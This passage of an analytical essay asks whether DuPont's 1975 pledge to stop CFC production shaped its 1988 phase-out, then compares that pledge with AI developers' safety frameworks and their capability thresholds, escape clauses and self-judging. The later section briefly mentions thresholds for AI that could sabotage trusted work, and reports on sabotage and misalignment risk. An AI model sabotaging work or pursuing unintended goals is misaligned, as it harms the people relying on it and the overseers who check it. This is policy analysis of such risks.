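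Government officials can penalize a company for breaking a public pledge even when investors do not. A company that needs permits, tax rules or a say in legislation deals with the same officials for decades, and they can penalize it in ways that do not affect its share price for years. DuPont's share price is therefore only partial evidence for the usual objection that broken corporate promises go unpunished. This argument is stronger for DuPont than for a company that rarely deals with government.

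R includes penalties that have nothing to do with the pledge. Suppose any company would lose 30 of the 50 for selling a product that people believe is harmful, and the other 20 is for breaking its word. At q = 0.9 and S = 60, a company without a pledge expects to lose 27 by refusing to stop, which is less than the 40 it would lose by stopping, so it carries on. A company with a pledge expects to lose 45 by refusing, so it stops. If S is 80, both companies stop. If q is 0.5 and S is 60, neither does. The pledge changes the outcome only when the other pressures on the company are almost enough to make it stop.

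One objection to the second premise is that the company itself decides whether harm has been shown. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes the company as saying in 1979, the year of the Academy's 16 per cent forecast, that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected" and that all the figures rested on uncertain projections. By accepting only a measured loss as evidence, DuPont could keep q low however bad the forecasts were.

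Vague wording doesn't always favour the company, though. Outsiders can apply the ordinary meaning of "reputable evidence", as the judges did with the smoke ball advertisement, and q depends on what they conclude, whether or not the company agrees. A report by a respected body can raise q quickly, which is one reason to name such a body in the pledge. If the pledge names none, the company can usually find an expert who disagrees.

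A company's concern for its reputation can make a pledge binding when the product is neither central to its business nor easy to give up. If the product is central, no loss of reputation will cost as much as giving it up. If the product matters little, the company may stop anyway, in which case the pledge has no effect. A company can move between these extremes over time. CFCs were a small and not very profitable part of DuPont's business, so giving them up would cost the company as a whole only a modest amount. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, buyers were also unlikely to resist the much higher price of the substitutes for long, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. DuPont could therefore gain a lot from selling substitutes, but only if governments stopped competitors from selling cheap CFCs.

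In practice, DuPont could also announce a slow phase-out, an option the inequality leaves out. This lets a company keep most of its sales for several years and gain time to develop a substitute. It may also escape most of the penalty, because people who would have punished a refusal to stop will often accept a plan to stop later. A slow phase-out is especially attractive when the pledge has no deadline.

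### Evidence from the chemical industry

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed every member to improve its environmental and safety performance. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but did not specify how much any company had to cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association had not expelled any member for failing to comply, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

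King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions that 3,606 American plants, owned by about 1,500 chemical firms, had to report to EPA from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production. Firms whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to belong to the programme.

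Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their part of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but this stricter test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither test showed that the programme helped. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts that had nothing to do with Responsible Care.

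The study's weak point is that companies chose whether to join. If the firms that joined had the pollution that was hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, strict rules at a company's plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for the whole company to join, without changing anything at its plant in Louisiana. This lets them separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins, provided that improvements at one plant do not spread to the others.

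In one analysis, plants owned by Responsible Care members did not cut pollution per employee any more than comparable plants owned by non-members. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-members. The average plant was cutting its figure by about 6 per cent a year, so joining would have cancelled out roughly a year of progress. Employee numbers are a rough substitute for output, and the increase appears only in some versions, so the safer conclusion is that Responsible Care made no difference on average.

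The programme changed later. In response to Lenox's work, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Neither study covers the later version.

King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, set up by American nuclear companies, which an earlier researcher had judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. It had twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and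 can find out what each company is doing. The Academy and EPA were informed outsiders in the case of DuPont's pledge, but they had no role in enforcing it.

### Evidence from climate targets

Responsible Care was vague, so its failure might only show that vague promises don't work. Corporate targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions are a better test of the second premise, because they usually contain a number and a year. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020. They later published the research in the journal *Nature Climate Change*, in 2025. Their working paper gives these outcomes:

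| Outcome in 2020 | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the firms whose target disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's 2020 financial statements did not mention the old target. Finnair had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

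The 61 per cent figure is weak evidence that targets change what companies do. There is no comparison group of similar firms that set no target, and companies may have chosen targets they expected to meet anyway. The pandemic also cut travel and industrial output in 2020, which would have helped some firms meet their targets.

Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the shortfall. None of the 88 firms issued a press release about it. The media covered three of the failures, all of which the firms had already admitted, and none of the targets that disappeared. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, trading volume, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings.

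A precise target is not enough if nobody checks it. If press coverage is a rough guide to q, 3 cases out of 88 gives about 0.03. With the invented penalty of 50 used earlier, the expected penalty for refusing would be about 1.7, and a company would break its word to avoid almost any real expense. DuPont faced much closer attention in 1988, when three senators asked about one specific promise. The climate results describe the ordinary case, in which a company's promise is one of hundreds and no particular person is waiting for an answer.

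Lu and colleagues also found that the media cover new climate targets widely and that some rating agencies reward companies for setting them. Companies therefore benefit from making the promise and lose little by dropping it, which makes it close to cheap talk. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

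## How much the pledge moved DuPont

DuPont changed its position on CFCs twice while its 1975 pledge stood. From 1980 to 1985 it opposed any new rules, but in September 1986 it came out for a worldwide limit on emissions. On 4 March 1988 it refused the senators' request to stop production, and on 24 March it came out for ending production. A good explanation of the company's conduct has to fit the three events from 1986 to 1988, and preferably its earlier opposition as well.

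People have attributed the change to the pledge and the senators' letter, the new science, the threat of stricter American law, and the profit DuPont expected from substitutes. More than one of these explanations can be true, so the pledge's importance depends on how much it adds to the others.

### The pledge and the senators' letter

There is little sign that the pledge made DuPont behave differently from CFC makers that had promised nothing, or that its managers discussed it when they made decisions. In 1980 DuPont helped to organise its competitors against EPA's proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had the help of DuPont officials, describe the pledge once, in their account of 1975, and never mention the senators' letter. They were looking for motives that the company played down, so the omission is some evidence that the pledge had little influence. But officials whose chairman had turned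 the senators down had little reason to bring the letter up.

If the pledge changed anything DuPont did, it was most likely the company's research on substitutes in the 1970s. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), a study of corporate power in the ozone treaty, puts DuPont's spending at about $70 million in the second half of the decade, several times the total of Smith's yearly figures. But a company that feared a ban would have spent even that much without a pledge. DuPont stopped the research in the early 1980s, when the danger of a ban had receded but the pledge still stood, which suggests that it had funded the research because it feared a ban.

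Three small facts about the senators' letter point in different directions:

- Company officials said on 24 March that the letter had not affected the decision. They would probably have said this either way, because admitting an effect would have conceded that Heckert's refusal was a mistake and shown other senators that such letters work.
- The Los Angeles Times reported that people generally regarded the letter as an embarrassment to DuPont. The newspaper had less of a stake than the company, but it was describing how the letter looked from outside.
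- DuPont's visitors left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter, when they went round the Senate that day. If DuPont had wanted above all to show that it kept its word, Stafford was the person to see first. Leaving him out could also be a sign of resentment, which would mean that the letter had hurt. Or he may have been busy. Heckert did write to him, since Stafford's office gave the press a copy.

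None of this is strong evidence. A bigger difficulty is that neither the pledge nor the letter changed between 4 March, when DuPont said no, and 24 March, when it announced a phase-out, so neither can explain the reversal by itself.

### The new science

If evidence moved DuPont, its policy should have changed soon after important findings, and other companies that saw the same findings should have acted too. The timing fits well, as DuPont announced its phase-out nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. Heckert later said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act".

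The political scientist Peter Haas gives the most developed account of how the evidence came to influence policy. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews and argued that an "epistemic community" drove the regulation of CFCs. By this he means a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers in several countries who shared a concern about ozone. They gathered the findings, took them to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas thinks their most important success was influencing the US government and DuPont, because those two changed the situation for everyone else.

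DuPont's own staff fit this account. Stephen Andersen, a former EPA official, recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021) that Mack McFarland had worked at NOAA, the federal atmospheric agency, before he joined DuPont. McFarland therefore belonged to both the scientific network and the company. He and Joe Steed took recommendations to management in 1986 and 1988, and management accepted both. Of the four explanations, this is the only one with a named person who gave the advice and a decision that followed within days.

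One problem with treating science as the whole explanation is that McFarland probably knew the panel's main results by the end of January, yet Heckert still refused on 4 March. Panel members may have had to keep the results confidential until publication, in which case the refusal is less damning than it looks.

The other problem is that the evidence did not settle what DuPont should do. Falkner points out that the panel's report prescribed no policy, and that DuPont could have gone on defending the Montreal Protocol's 50 per cent cut as a reasonable precaution, as most industries that used CFCs did. He also says that the report fell short of conclusive evidence for the theory. But Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that the report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Benedick is right about Antarctica, but Falkner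 is closer on the northern hemisphere, where the panel left room for other causes. Either way, companies reached different conclusions from the same report, so something besides the report made DuPont quicker to act.

### The threat of stricter American law

We would expect a company that fears a law to change its position when the law looks close and relax when it looks distant, and to prefer a rule that also binds its foreign competitors to one that binds only itself.

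The 1978 spray ban took a third of DuPont's CFC business, according to Smith, while European producers went on selling for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the ban lost American manufacturers about 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont's interest in substitutes faded when the Reagan administration lost interest in new rules. By 1986 Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September DuPont backed an international limit, and it later supported the Montreal Protocol partly on the understanding that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. The 1975 pledge would not have given DuPont a reason to set that condition.

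The law also required less evidence of harm than the pledge did. Benedick explains that a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act let EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. EPA needed no proof that damage had occurred, so it could have restricted CFCs on evidence that DuPont would have rejected as insufficient under its pledge.

This explanation fits 1986 better than 1988. When DuPont called for an end to production in March 1988, the Senate had just approved a treaty that required cutting it by only half. According to the Los Angeles Times, EPA's administrator did not call for more than the treaty required until September. But bills to go beyond the treaty were before Congress, Max Baucus had scheduled hearings for the following week, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials expected the panel's findings to bring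 the regulatory deadlines forward. DuPont therefore faced a real threat of stricter law, which the panel's report had just made more pressing.

### The profit in substitutes

CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little profit since the late 1970s. The spray ban left American factories with too much capacity, DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. Smith puts the after-tax operating income of the CFC business at 1.6 per cent of sales in the late 1970s and 3 per cent in the early 1980s. A 3 per cent margin on the $600 million of CFCs that DuPont sold in 1988 would be $18 million.

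The substitutes looked much better. If they sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, as DuPont expected, revenue would hold steady even if the company sold only a fifth to a tenth of the old volume. Any volume above that would be growth:

| Share of old volume kept | Revenue at 5 times the price | Revenue at 10 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 million | $600 million |
| 20% | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
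| 40% | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

DuPont's plan depended on better margins as well as higher prices. The company had spent more than $500 million on alternatives by 1993, and a 10 per cent yearly return on that would be $50 million, nearly three times what CFCs were earning in the calculation above. At the old 3 per cent margin, DuPont would have needed sales of about $1.7 billion to earn that much.

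According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont could expect much less competition in selling CFC substitutes than it had faced with CFCs. The new compounds were difficult to make, each needed a plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the half-dozen or fewer companies able to build one planned to specialise in different compounds. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division, as saying that with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70 per cent of that about to be "regulated out of existence", there was a tremendous market.

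If the prospect of selling substitutes drove DuPont, it should have supported controls on all CFC producers, opposed controls on substitutes such as HCFCs, and looked after the customers it hoped to convert. It did all three. It backed the Montreal Protocol and then fought limits on HCFCs. After the treaty restricted supply, DuPont kept CFC prices down when it could have raised them, and Smith reports that the company explained this as a way to keep customers for the substitutes.

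The loss of patent protection for CFCs explains little, if any, of the industry's support for the treaty, although it is a popular profit-based explanation and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, gave it as the reason. Smith dates the expiry of the patents to the 1940s, forty years too early to explain a change in 1986, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence. Expired patents had helped make CFCs a cheap commodity, but that had been true for decades.

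DuPont said that money played no part in its March 1988 decision. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont told Congress that "Not one time that week did anyone discuss" what the decision might do to the financial side of the business. This may well be accurate, because managers had already settled the commercial question in 1986, when they accepted a limit that they knew would lead customers to look for alternatives. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the announcement only sped up a change DuPont had begun two years earlier. They disagree with a Harvard Business School case study, which called the March decision a "very sharp" turning point.

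Managers did discuss DuPont's reputation that month, which is close to a financial concern. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, whom Maxwell and Briscoe call Malloy, argued that other producers would publicly leave the business if DuPont did not act. He wanted DuPont to announce first and take most of the credit. The company soon made its withdrawal from CFCs the leading example of its new environmental policy. Bedsole's testimony is therefore poor evidence of why the decision was so easy, though it is decent evidence of what people discussed in one week.

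Expected profit explains why DuPont was willing to give up CFCs, and even why it refused to stop immediately when it had no new refrigerant to sell. It does not explain why the company changed its mind between 4 and 24 March, because prices, costs and margins did not change in that time.

The profit was not certain either. The Los Angeles Times described the decision as a "high-risk race", with rivals in Japan and elsewhere working on the same compounds. DuPont then lost much of the market it had counted on. When electronics companies switched to other cleaning methods, it lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, the solvent CFC-113. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to Falkner. Congress took part of the gain from scarce CFCs through a windfall tax. But these setbacks came after the decision, so they are weak evidence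 of what DuPont expected at the time.

### Producers that had made no pledge

Comparing DuPont with CFC makers that had no pledge to keep would help show how much the pledge mattered. Pennwalt, Allied-Signal, the British company ICI and the German producer Hoechst are not known to have made any equivalent of DuPont's 1975 statement.

| Producer | First known support for ending production | End dates |
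|---|---|---|
| DuPont | March 1988 | About 2000 at first; stopped ordinary production at the end of 1995 |
| Pennwalt and Allied-Signal | By August 1988 | None given at the time |
| Hoechst | December 1988 | 1999 at first, then 1995; stopped in 1994 |
| Solvay | By April 1989 | 1995 |
| ICI | By about the spring of 1989 | End of 1995 at the latest |

DuPont was the first to call for an end to production, up to five months before its American rivals and nine months before Hoechst. But Hoechst, which had made no pledge, stopped production first. The dates for the two American companies come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, and most of the European ones come from Falkner.

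Hoechst is a useful comparison because its position was much like DuPont's, but it had made no pledge. CFCs were about 0.5 per cent of its turnover, and it was moving from cheap bulk chemicals into more profitable specialised ones. Its managers did not want bad publicity over such a small business. It announced its support for a phase-out after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut. Greenpeace was already campaigning against the company, but its best-known protest, when activists climbed cranes at the Frankfurt plant, came months after the decision. The small, unprofitable business and the prospect of government action were enough to move Hoechst.

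ICI is the harder case because it had much the same commercial reason as DuPont to want CFCs gone. It was close behind DuPont in developing HFC-134a, with a plant due only months after DuPont's. A week after DuPont's announcement, a member of the British parliament asked whether the environment secretary would meet ICI to discuss phasing out production. The minister who replied had no such plans and spoke only of ICI's growing investment in alternatives, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates. By June 1992 the government could say that both British producers would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995 (Hansard, 1992).

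Several things other than the pledge could account for DuPont's lead over ICI. American legislators were pressing for a phase-out, but British ministers were not. European companies had kept their spray-can sales through the 1980s and had more to lose. Benedick recalls that company executives sat on European delegations and that his team found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. DuPont also had McFarland on the panel, and as the largest producer it had the most to gain from going first.

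The American rivals faced the same law as DuPont and had the same science, so in principle they are the better test of the pledge's effect. But they decided to give up CFCs after the market leader had told every customer that CFCs were on their way out, and they might have kept making them if DuPont had. Malloy thought they were about to stop anyway, but he was trying to persuade his colleagues and may have exaggerated.

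The years before 1986 avoid this problem because no producer had yet changed its position for others to follow. Only DuPont had made a pledge, but in 1980, the year after the Academy forecast an ozone loss of about 16 per cent, it and its competitors opposed EPA's proposal through the same lobby group. If the pledge itself had much influence on DuPont, the company should have acted differently from its competitors then.

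Some companies that bought CFCs moved faster than any producer, also without such a pledge. In January 1988, two months before DuPont's announcement, AT&T said it could clean half of its electronics with a solvent made from citrus and pine, as Andersen recalls. In April, fifteen makers of foam food packaging agreed to switch by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. They had an affordable alternative, while DuPont did not yet have one for refrigeration.

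### Three claims about the pledge

People who credit the pledge may be claiming any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

There is very little support for the claim that the pledge caused the phase-out. Producers without pledges ended production at about the same time, under a treaty that governments tightened in 1990 and 1992. DuPont had started moving towards substitutes in 1986 for reasons unrelated to its 1975 statement. The chance that it would have held out past 1989 without the pledge seems lower than one in ten. The pledge could still have had an indirect effect, because Falkner regards DuPont's announcement as the key event in turning the treaty from a reduction into a phase-out. If the pledge brought that announcement forward, it also helped bring about the stronger treaty. But the parties had already agreed to review the limits from 1990, so this would have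 sped up the change by months, or a year or two at most.

The pledge isn't needed to explain the date of DuPont's announcement, and most of the evidence is against its having determined the form. The announcement followed the panel's report, and Malloy's wish to be first and the approaching hearings are enough to explain its speed. DuPont had pledged to stop production but instead announced the goal of an orderly transition, with no date. The one feature that traces back to the pledge is that Heckert wrote again to the three senators that day. Without their letter, he would presumably have sent the statement only to EPA and Congress.

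**The pledge made it harder for DuPont to refuse.** This is the most plausible of the three, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. Without the pledge, the senators could only have asked DuPont to support a stricter law, and the company could have answered that it backed the treaty. The pledge let them ask whether DuPont kept its word, and Heckert had to reply that it did. He based his refusal on what the evidence showed "at the moment". Eleven days later the panel published its findings, and DuPont could no longer give that answer.

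It is hard to say how much the pledge influenced DuPont. By 1988 the company expected enough profit from substitutes that leaving CFCs would cost it little, so a modest penalty for refusing could have changed its decision, but could equally have been unnecessary. Most industries that used CFCs kept to their old position that March and suffered no obvious harm, but none of them had just repeated a promise in writing to members of a committee that was about to hold hearings. If DuPont had still been refusing when Baucus's hearings opened, the senators would have had an obvious reason to ask about Heckert's letter of 4 March.

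## How AI developers' conditional safety pledges are written

AI developers publish their pledges in documents called safety frameworks, whereas DuPont made its pledge in one sentence of a newspaper advertisement. The frameworks match dangerous abilities in an AI model, the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot, to required safeguards or a halt. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability the company considers dangerous, such as being able to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon.

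### Where the pledges came from

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, included an early conditional pledge in its charter of April 2018. It feared that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would leave no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is more precise than DuPont's "reputable evidence". But OpenAI named nobody to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, so it would make that decision itself, even though it stood to lose by saying yes.

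Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. The word "implicitly" leaves about as much room for interpretation as DuPont's "prepared to". OpenAI (2023) followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document", and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024.

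Governments then asked for more such pledges. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the commitments set no penalty.

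Conditional safety pledges are usually called "if-then commitments", a name Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave them in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer commits to delay if a model has a certain dangerous ability and certain safeguards are not in place. People who disagree about how soon such abilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they arrive. DuPont's 1975 pledge had the same appeal for people who disagreed about the ozone theory. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky backed the company's 2026 rewrite of that policy and now thinks that specific commitments were a mistake.

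### The wording of the frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage work people have trusted them with, and one concerns AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to carry out itself and a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry. At the research threshold, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor their own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own measures at that threshold are mostly projects, such as keeping and analysing logs of all its critical development work.

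Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The next year, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter list "unilaterally".

A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for two situations that involve models past the research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
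- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It then delays until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. For that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model it must also have them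 during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

OpenAI also reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). OpenAI's conditions for doing so include announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor.

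Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them. In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise would not apply to a model that only matched what rivals already offered.

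The pledge closest in form to DuPont's is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the same sentence, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Like DuPont in 1975, he promised to stop on a condition he did not expect to be met.

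| Pledge | Trigger | Who judges it | What the company must then do | What lets it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, June 1975 | "Reputable evidence" of a health hazard from ozone depletion | DuPont named nobody | Be "prepared to stop production" | Nothing written |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Keep up its planned safeguards and justify the remaining risk in public; delay in two situations | "Cannot commit" to the stricter list alone; may end a delay if it loses its lead |
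| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in three areas | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its own staff | Have safeguards before release or, at Critical, during development | May "adjust" safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | Google's own governance bodies | Tighten security and review the case for safety before release | May depend on what other developers do |
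| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | Meta's senior managers | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | Abilities that rivals already offer do not count |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic stops believing that it can build AI safely | Anthropic | "Stop" | Nothing written |

AI developers promise less than DuPont did, because for most triggers they promise to add safeguards and carry on, whereas DuPont offered to stop. DuPont said nothing about its competitors in 1975, although it could have made the same argument about them that AI developers now make about theirs.

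### Where the AI pledges are tighter than DuPont's

DuPont never said how large a health hazard would have to be for it to stop making CFCs. Anthropic's research threshold is much more specific. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a major reason.

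In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, so their effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which is a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A year of 40-fold growth would be only about 1.7 times the normal rate and would not count. Despite this detail, Anthropic had to revise the threshold in April and July 2026, and it admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

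The AI triggers also call for action earlier. They depend on what a model could do, so nobody has to be hurt before a company acts. Anthropic's research threshold covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. DuPont did not apply this forecast standard of evidence to its own pledge in the 1970s.

In August 2026, OpenAI went further in practice when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had critical cyber abilities. The burden is then to show that a product is safe, whereas DuPont went on selling until somebody showed harm. Anthropic had reached a similar point by February 2026, when it wrote in its record of updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research (Anthropic, 2026). But ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than the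 company liked, so it published a sabotage risk report anyway.

DuPont also set no date for reviewing the evidence again, and its systematic review came eleven years after the pledge. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it starts using a model internally that poses much greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case for safety into numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is low. Outsiders can dispute each claim separately, which they could not do with DuPont's statement that it was prepared to stop.

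Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who must ensure that the company carries out the policy with enough resources. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the full Risk Reports. There is little sign that anyone at DuPont had similar responsibility for the 1975 pledge, and the company's work on substitutes lapsed in the early 1980s.

A lapse of that kind would be easier to spot at Anthropic, which publishes its safety goals and archives old ones in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In October 2026 it retired a goal on keeping its models in line with their published principles. It admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended when drafting the goal.

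### The company as judge and author

AI developers give outsiders more to read than DuPont's critics had, but the developer still decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do next. The officer also interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors, are told of the decision afterwards. Both must approve it in advance only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway.

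Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out a lot. The trust approves the choice of reviewer and can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. This improves on DuPont's pledge, since DuPont never agreed to let the Academy or EPA judge whether its condition had been met. But a reviewer can't stop a release, and the yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its policy covers procedure, not results.

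The standard of evidence for safeguards is vague too. Anthropic calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, but concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. A critic of OpenAI similarly argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had mostly not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

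According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI studies less understood dangers separately, but the main safeguards cannot be set off by a danger that nobody can yet measure, such as ozone loss from CFCs for most of the 1970s.

The companies can also rewrite their pledges. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Its board approves each change after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the change by the day it takes effect. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It sensibly explained that rushed tests are worse tests, but it had missed its own deadline and then set itself a longer one. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite likewise stopped treating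 mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

In a second post on Anthropic's 2026 version, Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That description fits most of the company's own list, but it is a little harsh because the duties to publish reports and to delay in two situations are commitments.

DuPont reinterpreted its 1975 text but never amended it. Open revision is more honest, because anyone can compare the versions, but it also makes it harder for critics to hold a company to its original words. Heckert had to answer for a sentence that was thirteen years old, and he wrote that DuPont stood by it. When a journalist asked Anthropic in May 2025 about a commitment from its first policy, which was less than two years old, a spokesperson called that policy "outdated", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic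 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Some of these documents now have legal force, which DuPont's pledge lacked. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new text and explains why. The companies have also separated what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to cover the legal duties, and Anthropic handles requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents. So a court might enforce the legal document but not the broader pledge.

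### Where the comparison fails

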